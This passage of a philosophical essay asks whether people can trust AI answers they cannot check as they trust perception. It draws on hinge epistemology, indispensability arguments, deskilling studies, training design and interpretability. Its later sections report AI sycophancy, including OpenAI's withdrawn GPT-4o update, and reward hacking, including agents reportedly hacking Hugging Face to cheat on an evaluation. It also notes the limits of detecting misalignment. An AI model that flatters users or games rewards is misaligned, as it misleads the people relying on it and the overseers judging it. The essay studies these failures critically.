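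People can't acquire all their hinges by weighing evidence, since they need hinges to know what counts as evidence. They acquire them by trusting. Coliva uses "hinge trust" to mean unquestioning reliance that comes before any assessment of trustworthiness. People can place it in other people, their senses, memory, textbooks or a climbing rope. A child learning the word "blue" can't first investigate whether her father uses it correctly. She has to believe him about many things before she has the language and methods to ask whether he is a good source.

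This is why Coliva separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something, while trustworthiness is a property of what they rely on. A speaker is trustworthy if they are sincere and know what they are talking about. The child's trust in her father doesn't depend on her having found out that he is trustworthy, and she may never be able to find out. People likewise trust their senses before they have found them to be reliable, and learn to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones later.

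Some hinges are more secure than others. All empirical inquiry presupposes what Coliva calls *de jure* hinges, such as the proposition that there are physical objects, and she regards them as part of what it is to be rational about evidence. Only some inquiries presuppose *de facto* hinges, such as my having hands or my name being what I think it is, and people can give these up. Around 1950, when Wittgenstein was writing, people took it for granted that nobody had ever been to the Moon. Galileo grew up certain that the Earth was at the centre of the universe and later rejected this belief.

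The reliability of AI could at most be a de facto hinge. People conducted empirical inquiry for thousands of years before AI existed, so inquiry as such doesn't presuppose that AI is reliable. The reliability of the senses is different, since nobody has ever investigated the physical world without relying on them.

### Growing up with an AI

Still, AI could become important to someone early in life. Imagine a girl called Mina who learned to read from an AI tutor, which also taught her what a century is and that people sometimes abandon cities. At six, she trusts it without question. She didn't choose it based on evidence, just as other children don't choose their parents that way. Coliva takes gullibility to mean ignoring signs that a source is untrustworthy, so Mina isn't gullible, because young children can't yet recognise such signs.

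Mina's childhood trust in her AI tutor comes closest to trust in perception. But Mina grows up and becomes an archaeologist. She can now compare what the tutor says about a site with what she digs up there. She has no way to check what it says about the city under the reservoir, and she has learned that training tends to remove the mistakes people can spot and leave the others. She therefore has reason to doubt those answers, and the fact that her childhood trust was blameless gives her no reason to dismiss that doubt.

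Coliva thinks that trust is normally the default, and that distrust becomes rational when a source fails seriously or repeatedly in normal conditions. In some cases, she says, people should at first neither trust nor distrust a source. A parent may have no reason to suspect a new babysitter but still check references before leaving a one-year-old with them. When experts contradict one another, it can be reasonable to wait before trusting any of them. Mina could likewise treat crop disease as a hypothesis without trusting the tutor, much as Coliva's driver, with no better option, takes a car that she knows isn't working properly.

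Mina will find this harder if the tutor also taught her what a good check looks like. Coliva observes that people protect their hinges from contrary evidence. If you buy two apples and three pears but find only four pieces of fruit in the bag, you assume that one fell out and still believe that two plus three is five. That is sensible for arithmetic, but someone who treated an AI's reliability the same way would explain away every sign that it was wrong. To give up this hinge, Mina would probably need teachers or methods that don't depend on the tutor.

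In the chapter *Hinges and AI*, Coliva (2026) argues that hinge trust explains people's trust in AI, where they have it, better than current accounts do. Hinge trust carries no moral connotations, so it doesn't require an AI to have goodwill or keep promises. According to the abstract, current debates about AI are really about its trustworthiness. Hinge trust explains well how people could come to rely on AI as unthinkingly as on their memory, but it leaves open whether the AI deserves that trust.

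Coliva also holds that hinge trust needs no rational support because it involves dependence but no risk. This is hard to reconcile with her own remark that trust exposes people to being let down. Separating dependence from risk may be mostly harmless for perception, which nobody can opt out of. But an adult who believes an AI's uncheckable answer when they could have suspended judgement is taking a risk in any ordinary sense.

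The philosopher Crispin Wright agrees that trusting a hinge is risky and thinks that people therefore need a warrant for it, which he calls entitlement. People have it by default, without needing evidence, because they could not inquire at all without taking some things for granted. Duncan Pritchard has objected that this shows only that taking them for granted is practical, which was also the problem with Alston's argument. Ohlhorst, in *Trust Responsibly*, defends Wright but admits that entitlement is arbitrary as it stands, since people could be entitled to any hinge in the right circumstances. He therefore limits it to the hinges that people need in order to exercise intellectual virtues, meaning good ways of forming and examining beliefs. Historians who decline to believe the AI about the city can still see, remember and reason, so neither version entitles them to believe it, unless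 AI becomes indispensable in some other way.

### Where the three answers disagree

Suppose the two teams of historians keep their AI systems for three generations without finding out which one is reliable. A reliabilist would say that the first team's beliefs were justified from the start and that the second team's never will be. On Alston's view, neither team had much of a case for believing its AI at first, but by the end both have a practical case. Coliva could say that the children on both teams trust their AI blamelessly, while the adults face the further question of whether it is trustworthy and have no way to answer it.

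The three answers differ most over the second team, whose AI is usually wrong. Alston's conditions allow its members to keep relying on the AI because nothing has discredited the practice, but their beliefs are unjustified under reliabilism, even though they could not have known better. The answers rarely differ for perception, because it is entrenched, people trust it from birth, and nearly everyone thinks it is reliable. An AI could become entrenched and be trusted by every child who grew up with it, yet still be wrong about most things people can't check.

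Step 4 concludes that beliefs from the source are *justified*. Neither Alston's practical argument nor hinge trust by itself establishes that. Reliabilism does, but only for an AI that is in fact reliable, so anyone who uses reliabilism to defend trust in uncheckable outputs still has to give a reason to think the AI is reliable.

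## Indispensability and the available alternatives

People can't do without perception, but they can decline to use AI. Someone who stopped trusting their senses couldn't safely cross a road, while the historians who asked about the abandoned city can ignore the AI's answer and carry on with their work. This difference might explain why perception deserves default trust and AI doesn't, but only if needing a method can justify the beliefs it produces.

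Enoch and Schechter argue that it can. They think reason requires people to engage in certain projects, such as making sense of the world around them, deliberating about what to do, planning for the future and evaluating their own thinking. A person is justified in using a method as basic, absent defeaters, if there is a required project for which two conditions hold:

1. The person can succeed in the project by using the method.
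2. The person cannot succeed in it if the method is ineffective.

Their inspiration is a story by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A blind man lost in the mountains feels a trail with his stick. The trail may lead to safety or over a precipice, and he has no evidence either way. He follows it step by step, because if anything can get him out, this can.

The blind man is justified in following the trail, but not in believing that it leads to safety. Enoch and Schechter accept this, but explain that perception is different because reason requires people to find out about their surroundings, and they can't do that without forming beliefs. Reason doesn't require the man to survive, and he can survive without believing that he will.

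Enoch and Schechter call their explanation a "vindication", a term they borrow from the philosopher Herbert Feigl. They mean an account of why people are justified in using a method, and one that shows the method in a good light. This differs from an independent vindication, which the blind man lacks for the trail and Enoch and Schechter don't offer for perception.

### Everyday projects

AI easily meets the first condition for many everyday projects. People can plan a journey or work out why the boiler has stopped by asking an AI. But it fails the second, because they could still do these things if every AI system gave nonsense answers, using maps, memory and advice from neighbours as people did before AI existed.

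A few people may depend on AI much more heavily. Enoch and Schechter suggest that a clairvoyant who needed his power to find his way around might be justified in relying on it, because it would then be much like perception. A blind person whose AI glasses describe the street might be in a similar position. But these descriptions are checkable, because the wearer will soon discover if the glasses have missed a lamp post.

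Being obliged to use AI is different from needing it in this sense. Enoch and Schechter imagine someone who threatens to make you misperceive the world unless you adopt an otherwise unjustified method. You would have a good practical reason to adopt it, but that wouldn't make its results more believable. To understand the world, you would have to use the method, but the method wouldn't have to work. Similarly, a historian who has to consult an AI to keep her job has a practical reason to use it, but that doesn't make its answers more believable.

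### Questions only AI can answer

The case that AI is indispensable is stronger in frontier science. If only an AI can discover why the city emptied, the second condition holds for that project because there is no other method, but the first holds only if the AI can give the right answer.

Enoch and Schechter illustrate this with an imaginary community that expects the future to be unlike the past. Its members can't make predictions without this rule, but they aren't justified in using it, because it can't give them successful predictions. A team of historians whose AI is usually wrong wouldn't be justified in relying on it either, however much they needed it. If they couldn't tell how accurate the AI was, they couldn't tell whether the first condition held.

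Reason would also have to require the project for which the method is indispensable, because otherwise people could give up the project instead of using the method. Enoch and Schechter say that we needn't all be amateur scientists. Reason requires people to make sense of the world in a modest, everyday way, and for this they need only be "pretty good" explainers. Someone who never learns why an ancient city emptied hasn't failed at anything reason requires, and neither had the people who lived for thousands of years without knowing what the stars were made of.

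Ignorance is harder to accept when a decision depends on the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a new fertiliser will ruin the soil in 80 years, and nobody can test this in time. A government can still make a good decision about whether to ban the fertiliser without believing the report. If a ban would cost £1 billion and prevent a loss of £100 billion, it is worth imposing as long as the report has more than a 1 percent chance of being true. Officials still need some idea of how likely the report is to be true, but they can leave open whether it is.

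The case for AI as a basic source of belief is strongest if ordinary life comes to depend on it. AI systems might run hospitals, power grids and markets using concepts that no human has mastered, and people might then be unable to explain or plan for everyday events without asking an AI. Both conditions could then hold for projects that reason plainly requires. But people tend to notice failures in everyday life, such as a power cut or a medicine that doesn't work, so they would have evidence about much of what the AI told them. AI is therefore most likely to be indispensable where people can still check it, and the answers they can't check mostly concern things they don't need to know.

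Even if people needed *some* AI, it wouldn't follow that they should trust a particular one. Reichenbach tried to justify a rule for predicting the future by arguing that it would succeed if any rule could. Critics showed that his argument supported infinitely many competing rules equally well. Enoch and Schechter can accept this because they don't mind if methods very similar to a justified one are justified too. The problem is more serious for the historians, because if one model gives disease as the cause and another gives drought, the need for an AI gives them no reason to prefer either answer.

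### Whether needing a method bears on truth

McPherson and Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, object that indispensability is the wrong kind of reason for belief. In their example, Hallie has taken a drug that lets her choose what to believe. A tone-deaf demon threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sings exactly like Ray Charles. Hallie ought to form the belief, but the threat is not evidence that the belief is true.

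They conclude that whatever makes a source justify beliefs by default must include some positive connection between the source and truth, a requirement they call Truth-Directedness. Many kinds of connection satisfy it, including reliability and the responsible pursuit of truth, but being needed for a project does not.

McPherson and Plunkett's main target is Enoch's later use of the idea to defend belief in objective ethical facts, which he thinks people need when they deliberate about what to do. They imagine Sally and an AI called Sparky, who have the same evidence, memories and ways of reasoning. The only important difference is that Sparky can't deliberate about what to do. On Enoch's view, Sally has some justification for believing in ethical facts that Sparky lacks, though she has no better evidence. McPherson and Plunkett find this very odd.

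The objection also applies to reading tea leaves. Enoch and Schechter would say that this practice fails to justify beliefs about a person's fate because nobody needs it for a required project. McPherson and Plunkett think a much better explanation is that the leaves have nothing to do with anyone's fate. Even if a person's life would lose all meaning without the leaves, the leaves would still be worthless as evidence.

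Enoch and Schechter's partial reply is that success in explaining already involves truth, since nobody counts as a successful explainer if all their beliefs are wildly wrong. That is a fair point about explanation, but it doesn't help the historians, who can't tell whether the AI's explanation succeeds.

Kelley gives a more developed reply in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification* ("zetetic" means having to do with inquiry). Kelley accepts Truth-Directedness and counts only projects that are part of being a successful inquirer, someone whose inquiries reach the truth often enough. Engaging with the external world is part of inquiry, and perception is indispensable to it. Sleeping isn't part of inquiry, even though people need sleep to inquire.

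Kelley then argues that being indispensable in this way is some reason to think a method reliable. If it were unreliable, people would normally find out and stop relying on it. They would then have to give up a project that successful inquiry depends on, and there would be few successful inquirers. Since there are many, such methods are probably reliable.

This is the best defence of indispensability, and it explains why perception's role in inquiry is evidence in its favour. But Kelley concedes that this reason may be defeated if there is evidence that we couldn't tell if the method were unreliable. People who rely on AI outputs they can't check are in that situation, so their continued reliance is little evidence that the AI is accurate.

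### Losing the alternatives

People might lose the skills that now let them manage without AI. The most discussed evidence is about doctors. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

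Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme at about the time the second period began. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, though this could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics find these last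 two results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Endoscopists using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. That rate was about three points higher than their rate without AI in the same period, and about three points lower than their rate before AI was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance, but if both are real, they show how a tool can come to seem necessary because people have become worse at working without it.

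A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among endoscopists after they stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often 13 endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, over 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced endoscopists' detection rate was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent after. The inexperienced endoscopists' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and then fell to 36.3 percent, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

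The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore be temporary. Their trial could have missed a modest change among the inexperienced endoscopists, some of whom did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

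Other experiments have tested people learning or practising simpler skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people took part in experiments on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, those who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

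AI's effect on people's unaided skill seems to depend on how they use it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some people received feedback meant to help them decide when to rely on the AI. They later did about as well unaided as people who had never used it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that short experiments don't establish a durable loss of skill. It also describes a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework marks but lowered their closed-book exam marks.

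Together, these studies make it plausible that heavy use of AI can leave people worse at working without it, but they don't show that experts permanently lose their skills. The greater danger is probably that newcomers will never acquire them. An endoscopist who gets out of practice can practise again, but someone who never learned needs a teacher, and eventually there may be no teachers left.

Aviation suggests which skills are most at risk. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls it the best-established case of skill loss from automation, and reports that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. People need similar abilities to notice when an AI is wrong.

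Nobody has ever had a way to check the answer about the city, so lost skills can't explain why the historians can't check it. But other answers could become uncheckable in practice if people lost the skills needed to check them. As long as people could relearn those skills, the AI would still not be basic in Alston's sense.

### Dependence that people brought on themselves

Suppose a town has thousands of letters written in an old script, and an AI transcribes them with 90 percent accuracy. Because the AI is convenient, people stop learning the script, and after two generations nobody can read it. The AI is then indispensable to anyone who wants to know what is in the letters, but it is no more accurate than before. It would be strange if people became entitled to trust it by default because they had forgotten how to read the script.

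McPherson and Plunkett describe a similar case, in which a demon temporarily switches off Declan's ability to deliberate without his noticing. On a straightforward reading of Enoch's view, Declan immediately loses some of his justification for believing in ethical facts, though his evidence hasn't changed. If losing an ability shouldn't reduce justification in this way, it is hard to see why losing one should increase it.

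Enoch and Schechter can avoid some of these results. They ask what people could do with their constitution held fixed, and the townspeople still have the eyes and brains to learn the script. They also say that what is rationally required of a person may depend on that person's abilities. If the townspeople really couldn't learn to read the letters, they might no longer be rationally required to know what the letters say, if they ever were.

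Still, people can reasonably rely on something even if it is their own fault that they need it. If Reichenbach's blind man got lost because he ignored a warning, he should still follow the trail. The townspeople's grandchildren aren't even at fault, since nobody offered to teach them the script. They have a good practical reason to use the AI, but they need something else to justify believing it.

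A town that relies on an AI to transcribe letters in a script nobody there can still read may have evidence of the AI's accuracy that doesn't depend on trusting it, if the last readers of the script left records. Suppose those readers checked 500 randomly chosen transcriptions and found about 450 correct. As long as the town keeps the same AI, that is good evidence of how accurately it transcribes the rest of the letters. The town could have kept such evidence up to date by teaching the script to a few people in each generation.

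### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

People who still have skills of their own must decide what to do with their judgement when an AI gives them an answer. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) compares two policies. Under AI Preemptionism, users replace their own reasons with the answer of an AI recognised as an authority. Under the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, users weigh the answer together with their own reasons.

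The main argument for replacement is that mixing in a worse judge's opinion lowers accuracy. Suppose an AI reads 90 out of 100 scans correctly and a doctor reads 70 correctly, each scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 scans, and the AI will be right on about 27 of those. If the doctor always follows the AI, she gets 90 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets only about 80.

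But a doctor who weighs reasons isn't choosing at random. In most disagreements, her evidence favours the AI because it has the better record. Suppose that in four of them she knows about an old operation that the AI was never told about, and the operation explains what the AI mistook for a tumour. If she overrules the AI in those four cases and follows it in all the others, she gets 94 right. Lange worries that an AI's success may lead users to assume that it has considered everything they know.

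Lange proposes that users defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The first situation covers the answer about the abandoned city. Both policies assume that the AI has demonstrated its reliability, but the historians' AI hasn't done so on questions of this kind. The historians therefore have no good reason to replace their own judgement with its answer.

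The historians will find it difficult to decide how much weight to give the AI's answer. Suppose that before asking, they thought there was a 20 percent chance that crop disease emptied the city. If the AI would answer "crop disease" 60 percent of the time when that was the cause and 20 percent of the time when it wasn't, its answer should raise their estimate to about 43 percent. If it would give that answer equally often in both cases, their estimate should stay at 20 percent. The historians don't know which of these is closer to the truth, and they can't find out by testing the AI on cities like this one.

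Lange argues that weighing also helps experts keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for reasons to overrule the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* offers some support, since it suggests that the effect on skill depends on how much independent thinking people preserve while they have AI help. But people can weigh an AI's answer only if they have reasons of their own. If a historian learned everything she knows about ancient cities from the same AI, her background knowledge may support its answer, but she would be counting one source twice.

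## Designed origins

Step 5 of the argument claims that AI shares the features that make it reasonable to trust perception. An obvious objection is that the two have different origins. Human eyesight evolved, while engineers build and train AI systems, relying on their own perception, memory and reasoning as they do so. People could draw any of three conclusions from this:

- An AI system's design is independent evidence that it is reliable, as a thermometer's design is.
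- Its design is a reason for doubt, because training may reward something other than truth.
- Its origin doesn't matter once people know how well it performs.

A source's origin stops mattering where people can test its performance directly. If an unfamiliar device matches a hiker's own thermometer every hour for a year in the desert, she can use it to measure temperature there without knowing who made it or why.

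The historians who asked about the abandoned city don't know how well their AI performs on such questions, so its origin is some of the little evidence they have. Suppose two companies each build an AI system that gets 98 percent of checkable questions right. One company rewarded its system for tracing answers to evidence, and the other for impressing a panel of readers. The historians would have some reason to prefer the first system, even though the track records are identical.

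If facts about the AI's design ever gave the historians good enough reason to trust its answer, the AI would not be basic in the circularity sense.

### Out of the same shop

Thomas Reid gave a famous argument from the origin of our faculties in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He was answering a sceptic who trusts reason but won't trust the senses until reasoning has shown them to be reliable. Reid asks why we should trust reason more than the senses. Both faculties came "out of the same shop", he says, and a maker who supplied one faulty faculty could easily have supplied two. Reid thought of God as the maker, but the argument works equally well if nature made both.

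Reid's argument shows that a sceptic with no particular objection to the senses has no grounds for trusting them less than reason. It doesn't show that the senses are reliable, since a faulty source could have produced two faulty faculties. A common origin isn't enough for trust either, because the tendency to wishful thinking has the same origin.

This argument is hard to extend to a faculty that people made themselves. Human reason produced AI, but it also produced horoscopes, so trusting reason doesn't require trusting AI. Someone can doubt AI without doubting human faculties, but doubts about human faculties do carry over to AI, because engineers who couldn't see or think straight would have had little chance of building a reliable system.

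A more promising version compares an AI's answers with one another. The same training produced the historians' 200 checked answers and the 800 unchecked ones, so on this version, if they trust the first group, they should also trust the second. But unlike Reid's sceptic, who knows nothing about how his faculties were made, the historians know that training may remove mostly the mistakes that reviewers can see, which gives them a specific reason to doubt the unchecked answers.

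### A design that aims at truth

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga made design central to his theory of knowledge. He uses "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he argues that a belief has warrant if it meets four conditions:

1. The faculties that produce it are working properly.
2. They are working in the kind of environment that suits their design.
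3. The part of the design plan that governs the belief aims at truth.
4. The design is a good one, so beliefs that meet the other conditions are very likely to be true.

A design plan specifies how something is supposed to work, in the sense that a heart is supposed to pump blood. Plantinga believes that God designed human faculties, but these conditions don't specify who or what the designer is.

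The third condition excludes some beliefs that come from healthy faculties. Someone with a serious illness may be more confident of recovering than the evidence justifies, because optimism helps people survive. The mechanism behind this confidence may be working as it should, but its purpose is survival rather than truth. The belief therefore lacks warrant, even if the patient recovers.

Being designed doesn't disqualify AI by Plantinga's standard, since he thinks somebody designed us too. But the design must aim at truth, and developers' wanting true answers doesn't guarantee that, because the result depends on their training methods. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its Claude models often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

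Plantinga also holds that a hearer gets warrant from testimony only if the speaker's belief has it. If the same goes for AI, the historians get warrant only if their own faculties are working properly and the process that produced the AI's answer was aimed at truth.

### Selection for survival and selection for reward

Evolution does not obviously select for true beliefs either. Plantinga argues that if unguided evolution produced our minds, we have no reason to expect our beliefs to be mostly true, because evolution favours useful behaviour whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who runs away from a tiger. Paul would be just as safe if he wanted to stroke the tiger and believed that the best way to do so was to run away from it.

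The usual reply is that errors like Paul's would have to keep cancelling out. If he thought running away was the way to reach things, he would also run away from fruit and starve. For tigers, fruit and cliff edges, true beliefs are by far the simplest way to act successfully. This is a good reply for perception of nearby objects, but weaker for subjects on which a mistake never harmed anyone.

Developers train language models in several ways, and each rewards something different. Most of the early training rewards a model for predicting text. Accuracy helps the model predict what people write about subjects they mostly get right, such as the capital of France. But if nine out of ten documents about a city repeat a legend that an earthquake destroyed it, a model that predicts those documents well will usually repeat the legend.

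Later training often rewards answers that people approve of, which favours true answers when people recognise them as true. Developers also reward the model for correctly solving tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. This is the closest of the three to rewarding truth, but it directly covers only questions whose answers can be checked.

An animal that misjudges a jump suffers the consequences whether or not anyone notices, but training can penalize a mistake in a model's answer only if something detects it, such as a reviewer, a program or a comparison with existing text. The training signal can therefore be weakest on the questions where people are least able to check the answers.

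A defender of AI can reply that human reasoning is in a similar position. People have learned a great deal about vanished cities and distant galaxies, though our ancestors' survival did not depend on being right about either. Skills that evolved for one purpose turned out to work for others, and a model's skill at checkable problems might carry over in the same way.

That is possible, but training on approval adds a problem. Raters can judge how convincing an answer about the abandoned city sounds without knowing whether the answer is true. Evolution put little pressure in any direction on our ancestors' beliefs about such things, whereas training on approval can push a model's answers towards whatever raters find convincing.

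### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened. In training, the company scores a model's responses with several reward signals, which reflect such things as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

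Suppose the main training signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, so training favours frankness. Adding a second signal based on users' reactions can reverse this. If the new signal scores the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9, and the two signals count equally, the frank answer averages 0.6 and the flattering one 0.75. Training now favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher.

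OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It completed the release on 25 April, recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

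The user trial was a poor test of whether the model was overly agreeable. Like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers, so an overly agreeable model could do well on both.

This was one update to one model, and its rapid withdrawal shows that people can catch such faults. But flattery is fairly easy to recognise. A model that favoured neat explanations of why ancient cities emptied would also please historians, who would find the fault much harder to notice.

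### Measuring sycophancy

Researchers have found sycophancy in many models. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared AI advice about personal conflicts with human advice. The AI systems endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They did so even when the users had behaved unsafely or unethically, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Advice about a quarrel differs from an answer about history, but these results suggest that what a user hopes to hear can affect the answer.

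Other tests use questions with known answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking "are you sure?" led models to change 46 percent of their answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks. Newer models may change their answers less often. The paper also reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced such changes to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones.

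Changing an answer is sometimes right, because the first answer may have been wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines sycophancy at different stages of training, therefore separates "regressive" changes, from right to wrong, from "progressive" ones, from wrong to right. If the historians object to "crop disease" and the AI switches to "drought", they can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or given in.

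They can still test the AI by having one historian ask the question while hinting that she suspects disease, and another ask it while hinting that she suspects drought. If the AI's answer follows the hint each time, it gives them no evidence about the city. If the answer stays the same, they have less reason to worry about sycophancy towards the person asking, but the AI could still be giving the answer that most readers would find convincing.

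### Whether language models evaluate anything

Some critics think the problem is deeper than a badly chosen reward. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models don't evaluate claims. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, selects one and repeats. In their view, this process distinguishes continuations by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. They also argue that models can't monitor their own uncertainty, and that even "I'm not sure" is generated the same way as any other text.

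The term "Epistemia" refers to the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. It persists even when an AI's answers are accurate, because the user has received a conclusion that no one has evaluated.

This reasonably describes a model trained only to predict text, but it fits models trained on checkable tasks less well. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem ten times, and a program finds that two of the attempts are correct. Training then makes the kind of reasoning used in those two attempts more likely and the kind used in the other eight less likely. Correctness now affects how likely the model is to produce each word, even though it still produces one word at a time.

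The results are hard to explain as imitation of existing text. Nobody had written a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to copy, and Lean accepted the proofs that AI models produced. There is also evidence that models carry some information about their own uncertainty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models could often estimate fairly well how likely their answers were to be correct.

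Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the proof checker does the evaluating. The checker does give the final verdict, but a trained model can often solve a new problem before any checker is applied to its work. Whether or not we call this evaluation, the model tends to reach the truth on problems of that kind. Their position is more plausible for questions without such a check, since success in mathematics doesn't show that the model also tends to reach the truth on those questions.

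Even checkable success isn't quite the same as truth. Models sometimes earn a reward without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

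Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, also found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built detectors for it. The models' internal activity therefore differs when they cheat on a task rather than do it properly, even when the output might look fine. This makes it harder to maintain that a model represents only how likely words are, though the signal does not indicate falsehood in general.

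An AI that doesn't evaluate evidence could still resemble perception, because an eye doesn't weigh evidence either. People check what they see by looking again, touching things and asking others. When they can't check an AI's answer in similar ways, it matters much more whether the AI itself evaluated any evidence.

### Looking inside a model

Researchers might avoid all these difficulties through interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers. If they could see that a model uses a good method, they would have evidence that it is reliable without having to believe anything it says.

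Perception can't receive this kind of support. Neuroscientists study how the eye and brain work together by looking at cells, scans and instruments. Their discoveries can reveal flaws, such as the blind spot in each eye, and help explain why vision works as well as it does. But they can't independently show that perception is reliable, because every observation behind them relied on it. Researchers who inspect an AI also rely on perception, but they don't have to rely on the AI. In principle, then, AI could have better support than perception has.

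Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact, but this proved hard to achieve. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted towards safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

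Inspection matters more with newer models. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and people can read it. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from reading the text about how it got the answer.

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that neural networks are much less tangled than people had thought, and that researchers can now understand most neurons (the small units of calculation that make up a network) in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if Cammarata is right, researchers could know what most neurons do without knowing that their combined answer is reliable.

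Interpretability tools can also find patterns that mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found areas of the brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The error came from running many tests without correcting for chance. If a scan covers 50,000 points, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of looking active by accident, about 50 will look active even when there is no brain activity.

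Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. An explanation of the answer about the city would mean little if the same method could produce an equally good one for an untrained network.

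It is also easier to find a fault than to rule one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is hopeful that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. But he thinks that failing to find misalignment "tells us little". The same is probably true of failing to find hidden errors, but a vindication would need some assurance that they are absent.

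Suppose the inspection succeeds, and researchers find that the AI answered "crop disease" because the excavation records mention many grain stores that people left full. The historians would still have to decide whether full grain stores are a good sign of crop disease. If they can judge that, they have their own argument and no longer need to rely on the AI's answer. If they can't, they know how the AI reached its answer but not whether it is right.

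Inspection could help more by connecting the AI's uncheckable answers to its checkable ones. If researchers found that the AI used the same method for the city under the reservoir as for 200 cities where the historians had confirmed its answers, they would have a positive reason to extend its track record, which Magnus's version of the Galilean strategy requires. Finding that it used a different method would be a defeater, for example if it weighed evidence where the records are rich but repeated the most popular story where they are thin.

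### When AI explains AI

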